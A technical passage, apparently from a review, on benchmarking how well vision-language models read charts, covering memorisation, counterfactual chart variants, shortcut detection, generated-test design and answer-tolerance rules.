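Together, the studies suggest that GPT-4's heavy reliance on memory went along with poor chart reading, and that the best models of 2026 can read most charts of this kind even when the data are new. Gemini 3 Flash's 93.68 per cent is close to the 93.29 that Gemini-3.1-Pro scored on reVLAT. The newer GPT-5.5 scored only 66.19, compared with GPT-5.2 Pro's 91.12, but Lee and colleagues had switched off GPT-5.5's reasoning. It scored 87.97 when it explained its answers.

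A high score on new data doesn't show how a model will answer when a chart contradicts familiar facts. Seto and colleagues had no version with the names hidden, so they can't tell whether the remaining errors came from misreading the chart or from favouring memorised facts. On one true-or-false question about a shaded map, GPT-5.2 was right only 1 per cent of the time, while people got 92 per cent right on the matching question in the original test. The model may have misread the shading or relied on memorised facts about the places.

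### What this means for FigureQA and DVQA

Hong and colleagues object that most earlier chart question sets used real-world data, so we can't tell whether a model read the chart or already knew the answer. The objection is fair for PlotQA and ChartQA, but not for FigureQA and DVQA. A model has no facts to recall about the labels in those two datasets, though it can still use language priors.

The arbitrary labels in both datasets also avoid the opposite problem, where a model answers wrongly by relying on a remembered fact instead of the chart. Random data alone don't prevent this. If DVQA had kept its random bar heights but named the bars after countries and the axis after population, a model might have read a chart correctly and still answered "China". In this respect the two datasets resemble the CVLAT charts with the names hidden, and they measure reading more cleanly than reVLAT does.

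The labels in FigureQA and DVQA make the charts less realistic, and they also hide whether a model prefers what it already knows to what the chart shows. This matters in practice because people often consult a new chart when the figures have changed, and a model that relies on memory will then give the old answer. Qwen3-VL-32B picked the chart's answer 73 per cent of the time when the names were hidden and 38 per cent when they were shown. Both datasets contain only the easier case, in which the names are hidden.

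## Do correct answers survive when the chart's data change?

A model may also have seen a published chart in training, along with a test question about it and the answer. To check for this, in May 2026 Jiang and colleagues made counterfactual versions of published charts for 440 questions from ChartQA, CharXiv and ChartMuseum.

### Rebuilding a published chart

Their system, Chartographer, relies on GPT-5.2 to write code, and goes through four steps:

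1. GPT-5.2 looks at the published chart and writes out its data, plus a Python program that draws it. Because the data are separate from the drawing code, the values can change while the design stays the same.
2. The program draws a copy. GPT-5.2 compares it with the original and revises the data and code, up to five times. People review the difficult cases and reject copies that have lost what the question asks about.
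3. GPT-5.2 writes another program that produces new data with the same structure. Ten random seeds give ten variants of the chart, with changes to values, rankings or trends that go beyond small noise.
4. GPT-5.2 writes code that computes the answer from the data. The question normally stays word for word the same.

One ChartMuseum question asks in which month a metals price index peaked. The answer is May 2024 on the published chart and December 2024 on one of the variants.

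Jiang and colleagues started with 462 questions and dropped those about charts they couldn't rebuild, such as diagrams of energy flows with many crossing paths. They kept 321 of 335 charts. Nine proprietary and six open-weight models answered the remaining questions. A language model judged whether each answer matched the correct one, and using a different judge hardly changed the scores.

### What happened to the scores

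Jiang and colleagues report four kinds of accuracy:

- *Original accuracy* is the share of questions a model answers correctly on the published charts.
- *Reconstruction accuracy* is the same share on the redrawn copies, which keep the original data.
- *Variant accuracy* is the share of correct answers on all the charts with new data.
- *Conditional variant accuracy* counts only the variants of charts whose original the model got right.

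The table gives the averages for each group of models, in per cent.

| Test | Models | Original | Reconstruction | Variant | Conditional variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | Proprietary | 91.6 | 92.2 | 88.6 | 92.9 |
| ChartQA | Open-weight | 83.1 | 82.7 | 78.4 | 85.1 |
| CharXiv | Proprietary | 59.2 | 65.0 | 61.6 | 72.6 |
| CharXiv | Open-weight | 35.2 | 37.5 | 34.6 | 47.3 |
| ChartMuseum | Proprietary | 56.7 | 57.1 | 44.7 | 57.9 |
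| ChartMuseum | Open-weight | 27.5 | 26.7 | 23.5 | 41.0 |

New data made little difference on ChartQA. On CharXiv, the proprietary models scored slightly higher on the variants than on the originals, but higher still on the redrawn copies, so the new data lowered their scores by about three points. Their scores dropped clearly only on ChartMuseum, by 12 points. GPT-5.4 fell from 70.4 to 55.4 per cent there, and for seven of the nine proprietary models the drop was larger than chance would explain.

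Redrawing did not cause the ChartMuseum drop, since accuracy on the copies was about the same as on the originals. People also inspected all 98 redrawn ChartMuseum charts and judged 138 of the 142 questions about as hard as before, two easier and two harder. Some copies are sharper than the published images, which might have hidden a loss from other effects of redrawing. But when Jiang and colleagues shrank the copies to half their width and height, five GPT models averaged 51.1 per cent, against 51.4 on the originals.

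### Success on the original is a biased starting point

Jiang and colleagues rely most on conditional variant accuracy, which measures how often a model that solved the original can solve the same task with new data. After getting a ChartMuseum original right, the proprietary models got 42 per cent of its variants wrong. Counting only the originals a model got right would produce part of this gap anyway, so the figure may overstate how many of those correct answers came without the ability to do the task.

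Suppose a model has an independent 70 per cent chance of answering any version of any question correctly. It gets 700 of 1,000 original questions right. It then gets 70 per cent of the variants of those 700 right, so its conditional variant accuracy is 0.70. The model appears to have lost 30 per cent of its correct answers, even though it has memorised nothing and the variants are no harder than the originals.

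This can happen even if the model always gives the same answer to a given chart. If only 70 per cent of the possible data sets are easy enough for it to read, the original charts it got right are the ones with easy data, and new data will often be harder.

The questions a model got wrong provide a check, because selection works in the opposite direction on them. The model in the example would get 70 per cent of the variants right for those questions too. Pooling the answers of all 15 models in the Chartographer experiment gives these percentages of correct answers:

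| Test | Original right: redrawn, same data | Original right: new data | Original wrong: redrawn, same data | Original wrong: new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 95 | 90 | 36 | 42 |
| CharXiv | 83 | 67 | 26 | 35 |
| ChartMuseum | 78 | 55 | 18 | 21 |

On ChartMuseum, 22 per cent of correct answers were lost when the chart was redrawn with the same data. The loss rose to 45 per cent with new data, so about half of it occurs without any change in the data.

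On CharXiv, changing the chart's data lowered accuracy on questions the models had originally answered correctly and raised it on those they had answered incorrectly, as expected when questions are grouped by their original result. GPT-5.4 got 85 per cent of the variants right when it had solved the original and about 65 per cent when it hadn't, so its result on the one published version was a fairly weak indicator of whether it could do the task.

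In one of two further checks on the conditional measure, Jiang and colleagues selected questions by success on the redrawn copy instead of the original. The average for all 15 models on ChartMuseum rose only from 51.2 to 52.8 per cent. But this check still selects questions by success on one version of the chart, so it can't remove the bias.

The other check was to rerun five GPT models twice. In the first run, a model got a ChartMuseum original right and at least one of its ten variants wrong in 321 cases. In 216 of them (67 per cent), the same thing happened in both later runs. This shows that many of the failures recur, but the criterion is easy to meet, because a model that gets each variant right 80 per cent of the time, independently, will miss at least one of ten in 89 per cent of runs.

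In all three runs, all five GPT models scored lower on the ChartMuseum variants than on the originals. The variant scores include every variant, whether or not the model solved the original, so selection can't explain the drop. Either the new data are harder to read, or the models had some advantage on the published charts.

### Stale and noisy answers

The wrong answers give some evidence about which it was. When a model solves the original but fails on a variant, Jiang and colleagues call its answer *stale* if it repeats the original answer and *noisy* if it is a new wrong answer. When proprietary models had solved a ChartMuseum original, 57.9 per cent of their answers to the variants were correct, 32.7 per cent were noisy and 9.4 per cent were stale. For open-weight models, 41.0 per cent were correct, 43.2 per cent were noisy and 15.8 per cent were stale. On ChartQA, only 0.5 per cent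 of the proprietary models' answers were stale.

A model that had memorised the original chart or its answer would give stale answers. One ChartMuseum chart shows activities as coloured bands along an axis of ages, and the question asks which of the "time wasters" lasts longest. The correct answer is watching television on the published chart but a different activity on one variant. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all still answered "Watching TV" on that variant. GPT-5.4 explained its answers for the two charts in almost the same words.

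Even this example doesn't clearly prove memorisation. The bands are irregular and have no marked endpoints, and the variant looks much like the original, so the models may have misjudged the lengths. Gemini's explanations also named two time wasters on the original and three on the variant, which suggests that it had looked at the new chart.

To measure reuse more generally, Jiang and colleagues had a language model rate from 0 to 100 how much the explanation for a variant repeated claims about the original chart. GPT-5.4's explanations scored 89 when its answer was stale and 59 when it was noisy, and the other two models showed a similar gap. But an explanation that reaches the same answer will tend to repeat the claims that support it, whether the model remembered those claims or misread both charts in the same way. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons can't separate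 memorisation from chance, harder data or misreading.

Some stale answers are also coincidences. If the correct answer to a question with four options has changed, a third of random wrong guesses will match the old answer, and if the question is yes/no, all wrong answers will. About 22 per cent of the proprietary models' wrong answers on these ChartMuseum variants were stale, which is about the rate that random guessing among five or six options would produce. But many of the questions have numerical answers, which are less likely to match by chance, so guessing probably doesn't explain all the stale answers.

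A model can also give an outdated answer by using a shortcut, without having memorised the chart. In *LegendBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3.5-27B about the rank of a series in a generated chart and changed only the order of the names in the legend. The model was right 58 per cent of the time when the series' place in the legend matched its rank, and 30 per cent of the time when it didn't. In the mismatched cases, 36 per cent of its answers gave the series' place in the legend. If the data changed and the legend didn't, a model that took ranks from the legend would repeat its old answer. A model might also repeat an answer because it is true of the real world, even though the new data contradict it.

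Noisy answers don't rule out memory either, because a model may have answered the original from memory, noticed that the variant was different, and then misread it. But memory of the original answer can directly explain only stale answers. Even if all the stale answers came from memory and would otherwise have been correct, the proprietary models' conditional accuracy on ChartMuseum would rise only from 57.9 to 67.3 per cent, and about a third of the variants would still be wrong.

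### Are the variants harder?

At least some variants are harder than the originals. In the metals question, the variant's axis labels August and November 2024 and February 2025, but not December, when the peak occurs. A model has to find the peak and then work out the unlabeled month. GPT-5.4 did so, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "November", the nearest label.

A more general reason to expect harder variants is that people often publish a chart because its data show something clear, such as a sharp peak or one bar far above the rest. Data generated by a program may have two peaks of nearly the same height. The people who checked Jiang and colleagues' charts for difficulty looked at the copies with the original data, so their judgements don't establish how hard the variants are.

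The results by question type are also consistent with weak chart reading. When the proprietary models had answered the original correctly, they got 79 per cent of the variants right for questions that printed text can answer, and 46 per cent for questions that depend on the marks. If memorised answers were the main problem, that would not obviously explain this gap, unless models rely on memory mostly when they can't read the marks.

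An experiment with nothing to memorise shows how far difficulty alone can lower a conditional score. Niu, Zhu and Che (2026), in *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, generated 500 plain bar charts with invented words such as "Bebe" as labels and asked for the exact value of each bar, up to 55. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 5,788 of the 5,932 questions correctly. Niu and colleagues then changed the charts in two ways:

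- When they raised or lowered the bar in question by one step of the axis, the model was right again on 5,654 of those 5,788 questions, or 98 per cent.
- When they doubled the numbers on the axis, so that each bar looked the same but stood for twice the value, it was right again on only 4,272, or 74 per cent.

The second change lowered conditional accuracy by 24 points more than the first, although the model couldn't have seen any of the charts before. A small misjudgement of height produces a larger error on a longer scale, and only exact answers counted as correct. InternVL3.5-8B was still right on 98 per cent of the questions after the first change and 87 per cent after the second.

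The same experiment gives good evidence that these models do read bars. When Niu and colleagues changed a bar that the question didn't ask about, correct answers stayed correct and wrong answers stayed wrong in over 99 per cent of cases. For questions that both models answered correctly before and after a change in the height of the bar asked about, they ran each model on the changed chart but replaced its internal values for one part of the image with those from the original chart. They then measured how far the model's preference moved back to the original answer, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Replacing the values for the area around the top of the bar, where the image had changed, gave 0.78 for Qwen and 0.94 for InternVL, compared with 0.33 and 0.49 for the unchanged body of the bar.

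Newer models may also be better at updating their answers, and Chartographer's 15 models don't include the strongest ones of late 2026. In LegendBench, Zhang and colleagues compared two kinds of change to a chart's legend. Some only rearranged or resized the legend, so the answer should have stayed the same. Others changed which series a colour or marker stood for, so the model had to follow the new legend. GPT-4.1 mini kept its correct answer 61 per cent of the time after the first kind of change, but followed the new legend correctly only 31 per cent of the time after the second. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 77 and 80 per cent respectively.

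### Generated charts as a test of published ones

The best evidence that models can fail on new versions of the same tasks comes from synthetic charts, even though ChartMuseum's designers chose published charts partly because generated ones seemed too simple. Like FigureQA's charts, every Chartographer variant comes from a program that draws unpublished data and computes the answer.

The main difference is that the generator starts with a published chart's labels and design and a question from the test that included the chart. It usually leaves the question unchanged but generates new data with known answers. This changes the answer while avoiding DVQA's odd subjects.

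The method also shares some weaknesses with other generators. A language model writes the answer code, and new data can produce cases the code doesn't handle, such as a tie for first place. The program would then mark a reasonable answer wrong, and the error would look like a noisy answer. The scores on the redrawn copies suggest that the code works on the original data, but they don't show whether it works on data found only in the variants.

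Jiang and colleagues also introduce an error in the other direction by counting every variant, including those where the new data happen to leave the answer unchanged. A model that ignored the new chart and repeated its old answer would get credit for those.

### Changing the question instead of the chart

A test can require a new answer without redrawing the chart. *Chart-HQA* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) added an assumption to questions from ChartQA, such as that one value in the chart doubles. The model sees the original chart and has to work out what the answer would be. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and seven people experienced in reading charts checked them and kept 63.4 per cent, leaving 2,173 questions about 947 charts.

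All 18 models scored much lower than on ChartQA. GPT-4o fell from 85.7 to 62.5 per cent, Qwen2.5-VL-72B from 89.5 to 66.4, and ChartLlama, a model specialised in charts, from 69.7 to 17.2. Chen and colleagues attribute such drops to models relying on memory instead of understanding the chart. For example, they show that LLaVA-1.5, an older model, gave the same answer about the land areas of China and the United States when the two values were swapped and when there was no chart.

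The drops are weak evidence for that explanation, because the new questions are harder in other ways. A model has to interpret the assumption, apply it to the right value, and often do more arithmetic. In one example, the assumption changes the highest green bar but not the correct answer. GPT-4o ignored the change, while three other models used it in their answers. This is a mistake in following the question, which people might also make.

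DePlot's results also suggest that reasoning is part of the difficulty. GPT-3.5's accuracy when answering from DePlot's tables fell from 76.7 to 49.5 per cent, while the specialist chart models that answer directly from the image all lost more than half of their accuracy. MatCha, for example, fell from 64.2 to 21.3 per cent.

An added assumption does not fully prevent a model from using its memory either. The assumption makes a memorised answer useless in most cases, but a model that remembered the chart's data could apply it to those numbers without looking at the picture.

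### Training on pairs of charts

Pairs of charts with different answers can also be used to train a model. In *Learning More from Less*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 edit the plotting code of existing synthetic charts so that the same question got a new answer while everything else stayed the same. People checked 100 of the resulting pairs and accepted 98.

Suppose the original chart has answer A and the edited one has answer B. The training pushes a model towards two preferences:

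P(A | original chart) > P(B | original chart)

P(A | original chart) > P(A | edited chart).

The first teaches the model to choose the answer that fits the chart it sees. The second makes the answer depend on the image, because a model that ignored the image would give A the same probability both times.

Training on about 4,000 pairs raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on CharXiv from 61.4 to 68.9 per cent, while ordinary training on 300,000 question-answer pairs from the same source raised it to 67.4. On ChartQA, training on the 4,000 pairs raised the score from 83.0 to 87.0, and ordinary training raised it to 85.3. Two other models also improved on CharXiv, but one of them, Qwen3-VL-8B, did not improve on ChartQA.

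The gain seems to come from comparing the charts, since training on them separately helped less. When Bao and colleagues used standard training on both charts from each pair, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored only 65.1 per cent on CharXiv.

Bao and colleagues had a model rate how alike the two charts in each pair looked. Training on the less similar half of the pairs gave a score of 69.3 per cent on CharXiv, while training on the more similar half gave 61.8 per cent, barely more than no training at all, so the method seems to work best when the change is easy to see. Some edits changed only printed text, such as a name in the legend or the highest number on the axis, so part of the improvement may come from reading text better.

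Bao and colleagues tested their models on five ordinary benchmarks, three of them synthetic, in which each chart has one fixed set of data. The higher scores show that the pairs are efficient training material. Whether a model trained this way would keep more of its correct answers on Chartographer's variants is still unknown.

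## How can a generated chart test be built to rule out shortcuts?

Jiang and colleagues could change the answers to existing questions only because a program held the data behind each redrawn chart. That control is the main argument for generated tests. The designer knows the exact answer to every question, can change one feature of a chart without changing the rest, and can make new items when models have learned the old ones.

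### What a generator can control

A histogram groups values into bars, so it doesn't show the median of the original values. Checking an estimate of that median requires the values themselves. Naiman, Evans and Seo (2026), in *What Lies Beneath*, found that chart datasets with histograms tend to leave out the data or share them already grouped. They generated 80 histograms of their own and kept the data. They accept that training a model on synthetic charts can make it worse at real tasks, but argue that for measuring accuracy on simple questions, "synthetic data allows for a more controlled study".

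One test used 80 generated histograms with the same fonts, colours and labels. In 40 of them, the data came from two overlapping bell curves and only the number of bars changed, from 10 to 60. The other 40 had 50 bars and between one and five bell curves. Two people and GPT-5-nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, estimated the median and the number of curves. At each number of bars, the people's and the model's errors on the median did not differ detectably. All three miscounted the curves more as the number of curves grew. With ten charts per setting, the test could detect only large differences. Still, nobody could run this experiment on published histograms, because they differ in many ways at once.

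*EncQA* (Mukherjee and Ren, 2025) does something similar for the ways charts show data. It combines eight tasks, such as giving a value or finding an outlier, with six visual features: position, length, area, lightness, hue and shape. Almost every combination has at least 25 charts. GPT-4o gave the right value 54 per cent of the time when the chart showed it by position, 38 per cent by length, 20 per cent by area and 16 per cent by lightness. ChartQA's human-written test questions couldn't have revealed the problem with lightness, because none of their charts use lightness to show a quantity.

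In one EncQA task, models had to name the shape or colour whose number of marks differed from the others. Several scored about 50 per cent because they were right nearly every time when the outlier had the fewest marks and almost never when it had the most. Someone collecting published charts would need luck to find enough of both kinds to show this. Mukherjee and Ren call EncQA's controlled design "a key enabler for targeted measurement" of such differences, and anyone can use their code to make more charts of a kind they want to study.

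### Templates that locate a failure

Fixed templates are useful for the same reason. Gupta, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Question Answering on Charts Through Effective Pre-training*, wrote 33 templates, each to test a particular ability, and applied them to 400 charts from Our World in Data. They tested MatCha, which answers from the image, and DePlot, which turns the chart into a table for a language model. These are some of the failure rates, in per cent.

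| Template | MatCha | DePlot |
|---|---|---|
| Is a certain colour present? | 98.9 | 99.5 |
| Is it a bar chart or a line chart? | 99.4 | 74.9 |
| Give a value from the original chart | 63.5 | 0.8 |
| Give a value after sorting the bars | 13.3 | 1.6 |
| Give a value after adding an unrelated bar | 35.0 | 1.1 |
| Add up values | 99.5 | 45.8 |

An overall ChartQA score wouldn't show that DePlot nearly always finds a value but gets almost half of all sums wrong. Results on the templates also suggest that MatCha is sensitive to the order of the bars, which is irrelevant to the question. Gupta and colleagues write that adding an unrelated bar also reduces performance, but MatCha failed to find values less often with the extra bar than on the original charts.

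The failure rates near 100 per cent are suspicious, because random guessing on a yes-or-no question about whether a colour is present would fail only half the time. A model that fails 99 per cent of the time probably isn't answering in the expected form, so its score is weak evidence of whether it can see colours.

Gupta and colleagues then gave MatCha extra training on colours, chart types, summary statistics and comparisons. Its failure rate on the colour template dropped to 15.6 per cent, but its score on ChartQA's human-written questions rose only from 28.7 to 30.1. Templates can pinpoint a fault without showing how much it matters for the questions people ask.

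### Choosing the data and the drawing

A designer first has to decide where the numbers come from, because invented numbers can produce unrealistic charts, such as one whose percentages add up to 275. One remedy is to copy the spread of values in real tables but invent the names, which keeps the numbers plausible and prevents a model from answering from memory.

Even a plausible distribution makes answers easy to guess if every chart uses the same one. Mukherjee and Ren drew nearly all of EncQA's values from a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, and they count answers within 5 per cent of the true value as correct. "50" is therefore correct for any value from 47.6 to 52.6, which covers 38 per cent of cases. If a question asks for the average of five such values, "50" is correct about 74 per cent of the time. The models they tested don't seem to have used this shortcut.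 None of the five with detailed results got more than 20 per cent of values right when reading them from area or lightness, about half the score that always answering "50" would get. But a model trained on new EncQA questions could quickly learn to answer "50". Giving each chart its own mean and spread would prevent this.

*The scale has to match the variable.* If the generator records whether each variable is a name, an ordered category or a number, it can space years in proportion to the time between them and use logarithmic axes only for quantities that people plot that way. This prevents charts that mislead by accident and answer keys that mark a misreading of them as correct.

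The designer should also hold out a whole plotting library from training. FigureQA's swapped colours and DVQA's new words left the fonts, margins and layout rules unchanged, so a model could depend on those and still pass. If all the training charts come from Matplotlib, half of the test charts could come from Altair, the library behind EncQA, with matching data and questions. Any drop in score on the Altair half would measure how much the model depends on Matplotlib's style. This works only for models trained on the designer's charts, because general vision-language models have probably seen plenty of output from both libraries.

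Holding out a set of templates from training prevents a model from succeeding by learning the question forms. The held-out templates need to involve a new operation, such as counting the bars taller than X when the training questions only compared two bars. Templates that only reword an operation from training are a weaker test.

Printing data labels on only half of the charts and comparing scores on the two halves shows how much of a score comes from reading text. The program that generates the charts should choose the labelled half at random, so that labels don't become a clue to the answer. Mukherjee and Ren went through the 1,250 human-written questions in ChartQA's test set and judged that printed text was enough to answer 81 per cent of them.

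Finally, people should answer a sample of the questions, and the designer should drop those they can't answer. This keeps the test from grading models on differences that exist in the data but aren't visible in the chart, as with FigureQA's smoothness questions. A general rule works better than a list of bad questions because it also covers questions nobody checked. For example, if people can't tell which of two bars is taller when the tops are less than three pixels apart, the generator can reject every such comparison.

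People's measured accuracy can depend on how they give their answers. Naiman and colleagues had annotators both type the median and draw a line at it, and the drawn lines were more accurate. A designer who judged by the typed numbers alone might drop questions that people can resolve. Questions about misleading charts also need an exception, since people's mistakes are often what they are meant to test.

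Even carefully generated charts differ from real ones. Evans and colleagues' program adjusts fonts and layout until nothing overlaps, but they acknowledge that their figures lack the irregular layouts of real publications and the colour conventions of particular fields.

### Which bar should change?

Pairing each chart with a variant that has a different answer to the same question prevents a model from relying on the question's wording or on remembered facts. Which other shortcuts the pair rules out depends on which mark the designer changes.

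In the earlier five-bar chart, Tomato is tallest at 81 and Aqua is next at 62, so the answer to "Is Tomato the maximum?" is "yes". Lowering Tomato to 50 changes the answer to "no", but a model that checks only whether the named bar is above 67 gets both charts right. If the designer instead raises Aqua to 90 and leaves Tomato at 81, that model answers "yes" twice and fails the pair. The axis must also stay the same. If the program stretches it to fit Aqua, Tomato's bar gets shorter in the picture, and the model may answer "no" without comparing the bars.

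When the answer is a number, the two correct answers in a pair must be far enough apart that no single response is accepted for both. If they are 100 and 105 and the test accepts answers within 5 per cent, a model that answers "102" both times gets credit for the pair without detecting any change. With a smaller value of 100, the larger must be above about 110.5 to prevent this.

It also helps to include variants whose answer stays the same. *ChartAB* (2025) tests whether models can find the differences between two charts. Some pairs differ in a few data values, and others differ only in an attribute such as colour, legend position or text style. In a test that shows one chart at a time, a recoloured copy would check whether a model gives the same answer when only the colours change.

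### How close is close enough?

Relaxed accuracy is simple to compute. *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (2026) writes out the usual rule, which for a true value y and an answer ŷ amounts to

|y − ŷ| / |y| ≤ 0.05.

The margin depends on the size of the value, not on how precisely anyone can read the chart. On a line chart whose axis runs from 900 to 1,100 with a gridline every 10, if the true value is 1,000, any answer from 950 to 1,050 counts as correct, even though an answer at either end of that range is off by five gridlines, or a quarter of the plot's height.

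On a bar chart whose axis runs from 0 to 100 with a gridline every 20, the rule accepts answers from 3.8 to 4.2 for a bar of 4. If the plot is 400 pixels high, that allows an error of less than one pixel in either direction. The rule therefore rejects a careful reader's estimate of 5, even though it accepts a careless reader's estimate of 1,040 on the line chart.

A 5 per cent margin becomes too strict when the correct answer is near zero. The data in Naiman and colleagues' histograms lie between −1 and 1. For a median of 0.02, the margin would be 0.001, or one two-thousandth of that range. They avoided the problem by analysing the distance between each estimate and the true median. When the answer is a year, a 5 per cent margin is far too wide, so *ChartQAPro* (2025) requires an exact match for years but keeps the margin for other numbers.

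A smaller percentage doesn't solve this. *Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?* uses 2 per cent for every chart. People correctly answered 93.7 per cent of the questions about its synthetic line charts and 90.1 per cent of those about its synthetic bar charts, but only 56.7 per cent of those about its synthetic area charts. A model's score on such a test therefore depends heavily on the mix of chart types.

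The margin can also determine which model scores higher. *PlotPick* (2026) compared several vision-language models with DePlot at margins of 1, 2, 5 and 10 per cent. On PlotQA, every vision-language model's score fell more than DePlot's as the margin tightened, and the two strongest models' lead over DePlot depended on using the 5 per cent margin. The researchers acknowledge that they chose this margin after seeing results. On another dataset, ChartX, eight of nine models beat DePlot at every margin. Reporting scores at several margins takes little extra work and would show when a ranking depends on the margin.

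For 51 of its 100 questions, *Chartography* accepts answers within ranges set by experts instead of applying a single percentage margin. Another 25 need an exact number, and the other 24 have answers that aren't numbers. The table compares four of the expert ranges with the ranges a 5 per cent margin would give.

| Reading | Answer | Expert range | 5 per cent margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind speed from a contour map (mph) | 150 | 140–150 | 142.5–157.5 |
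| Median height of four-year-old girls (cm) | 101.0 | 100–101 | 96–106 |
| Width of a stone bed below a pipe (ft) | 30 | 29–31 | 28.5–31.5 |
| Temperature at which a compound forms in an alloy (°C) | 350 | 330–370 | 332.5–367.5 |

For the stone bed and the alloy, the percentage rule and the gridline rule nearly agree. On the growth chart, the percentage rule would accept errors ten times as large as the half centimetre the gridlines allow. On the wind map, it would wrongly reject an answer of 141 and wrongly accept 157.

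Expert ranges can also be disputed. The accepted range for the growth chart stops at 101, so a model that answered "101.5" got no credit. A range of half a centimetre either side of 101.0 would have included that answer.

Experts can't consider each of 10,000 generated questions, but a generator can set the margin of error from the spacing of the gridlines it drew. It could, for example, accept errors of up to a tenth of the gap between gridlines. The margin would then be 1 for the value of 1,000 on the fine grid and 2 for the value of 4 on the coarse grid. People could read a sample of the charts to check whether a tenth is right. Charts with data labels need no such allowance. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well software extracts the contents of documents, also allows small differences when a chart's values have to be estimated from an axis.

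The grading program needs testing as well. Doulcet and colleagues take a correct output, introduce one known error, and check that the score falls by enough. One such error was an added decimal point in a table, turning 35 into 3.5, which their program sometimes treated as rewording. After they fixed this, the share of tables that lost the required ten points rose from 56 to 98 per cent.

Units cause similar trouble because "3,000" and "3K" are the same answer written differently. *ChartAgent* (2025) uses GPT-4o to convert the model's answer and the correct one to the same form before a program compares them. In a manual check of 100 examples per dataset, more than 97 per cent of these conversions were accurate. A generator can avoid most of this work by stating the unit in the question.

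### Scoring 200 pairs

Suppose a designer generates 200 charts and gives each one a variant, for 400 charts in all. Each pair has one yes/no question, whose answer is yes for one chart and no for the other. A model sees one chart at a time and gets credit for a pair only if both answers are right. The table shows how four imaginary models would score.

| Model | Single questions right | Pairs right |
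|---|---|---|
| Always says "yes" | 200 of 400 (50%) | 0 of 200 (0%) |
| Guesses at random | About 200 (50%) | About 50 (25%) |
| Reads 140 pairs, says "yes" to the rest | 340 (85%) | 140 (70%) |
| Reads 140 pairs, guesses the rest at random | About 340 (85%) | About 155 (77.5%) |

The last two models read equally well and tie on single questions, but the one that guesses at random does better on pairs because it gets about a quarter (0.5 × 0.5) of its 60 unread pairs right. Pair scores therefore still contain some luck. If 25 per cent counts as zero, as in the earlier rescaling of blind scores, the random guesser's pair score falls from 77.5 to 70, the percentage of pairs it read. The same correction would be wrong for the model that always falls back on "yes", since it gained nothing by luck. Publishing both scores, along with how often a model gave the same answer to both charts, lets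 readers tell these cases apart.

With 200 pairs, a score of 77.5 per cent has a margin of error of about six points either way. If half of the pairs have data labels, the margin for each half is about eight points, and dividing the halves again between two plotting libraries raises it to about twelve. A drop of five points between libraries would then be weak evidence of a real difference. Four times as many pairs would halve these margins. A generator can easily produce the 600 extra pairs, while someone collecting published charts would have to find and check them.

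### Training a model on the questions alone

Pairs keep the answers to yes/no questions from being predictable, but a test will usually have other questions, whose answers may follow patterns the designer didn't foresee. Brown and colleagues recommend looking for such patterns before release by training a text-only model on the test itself.

One way to find shortcuts is to split the test questions at random into five parts, train a model on the questions and answers from four parts without the images, and then test it on the fifth. Repeating this with each part held out in turn means that every question is answered by a model that hasn't trained on it. The average score estimates how much of the test a model could learn to answer without seeing the images. Each question also gets its own score, and a high score means that a model can probably answer it using a shortcut. This took about 36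 minutes on one processor for the 5,130 questions of VSI-Bench, a test about videos of rooms.

A second, simpler program helps find the cause. It works from features such as the question type and the object named, and shows which of them predict the answer. For questions about the size of objects, nearly all of the predictive power came from the average size of that kind of object, because some kinds, such as dishwashers, barely vary in size.

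How the designer splits the questions affects the result, because a model may learn something from one question about a room that helps it answer another in a different part. When Brown and colleagues kept each room's questions together, the simpler program's score fell from 43.0 to 38.8 per cent, though the language model's gain hardly changed. The split matters even more for paired charts. A model trained on "Is Tomato the maximum?" with the answer "yes" will tend to say "yes" to the same question about the variant, where the answer is "no". Splitting pairs across parts would therefore push the blind score below 50 per cent and could hide a real pattern elsewhere in the test.

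A designer who knows which questions are exploitable can delete them. Brown and colleagues used hand-written rules to remove 54 per cent of the questions in VSI-Bench. The score of a model trained on similar questions fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without the videos and from 57.1 to 48.7 with them. The gap between the two scores, which is the part that depends on seeing the videos, grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4, so the choice of questions mattered. Automatic filtering widened the gap less, to between 14.1 and 14.7 points.

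Deleting questions also changes what the test measures. The rules removed 85.7 per cent of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3 per cent of the easy ones. If a test had 100 of each, a model that got 80 per cent of the easy questions and 40 per cent of the medium ones right would score 60 per cent. After cuts of that size, 98 easy and 14 medium questions would remain, and the same model would score 75 per cent. Brown and colleagues therefore released the filtered set as a separate test instead of a replacement.

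Filtering can also create new patterns. If "1" is the most common answer to a counting question and the filter removes most of those items, a model can learn that the answer is rarely "1". Brown and colleagues warn that this can happen, but they did not repeat their audit on the filtered set.

Someone who has the generator can correct it and draw new charts, which is better than deleting questions. If too many of the counting questions have the answer "1", the program can choose thresholds that spread the answers evenly without changing the mix of question types. The trained model can then be used to check the new version.

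A designer could also check for artefacts in the image by training a model on the questions together with charts whose bars, lines and slices have been erased. The model would have to rely on the text, the axes or the layout for any answers it learned.
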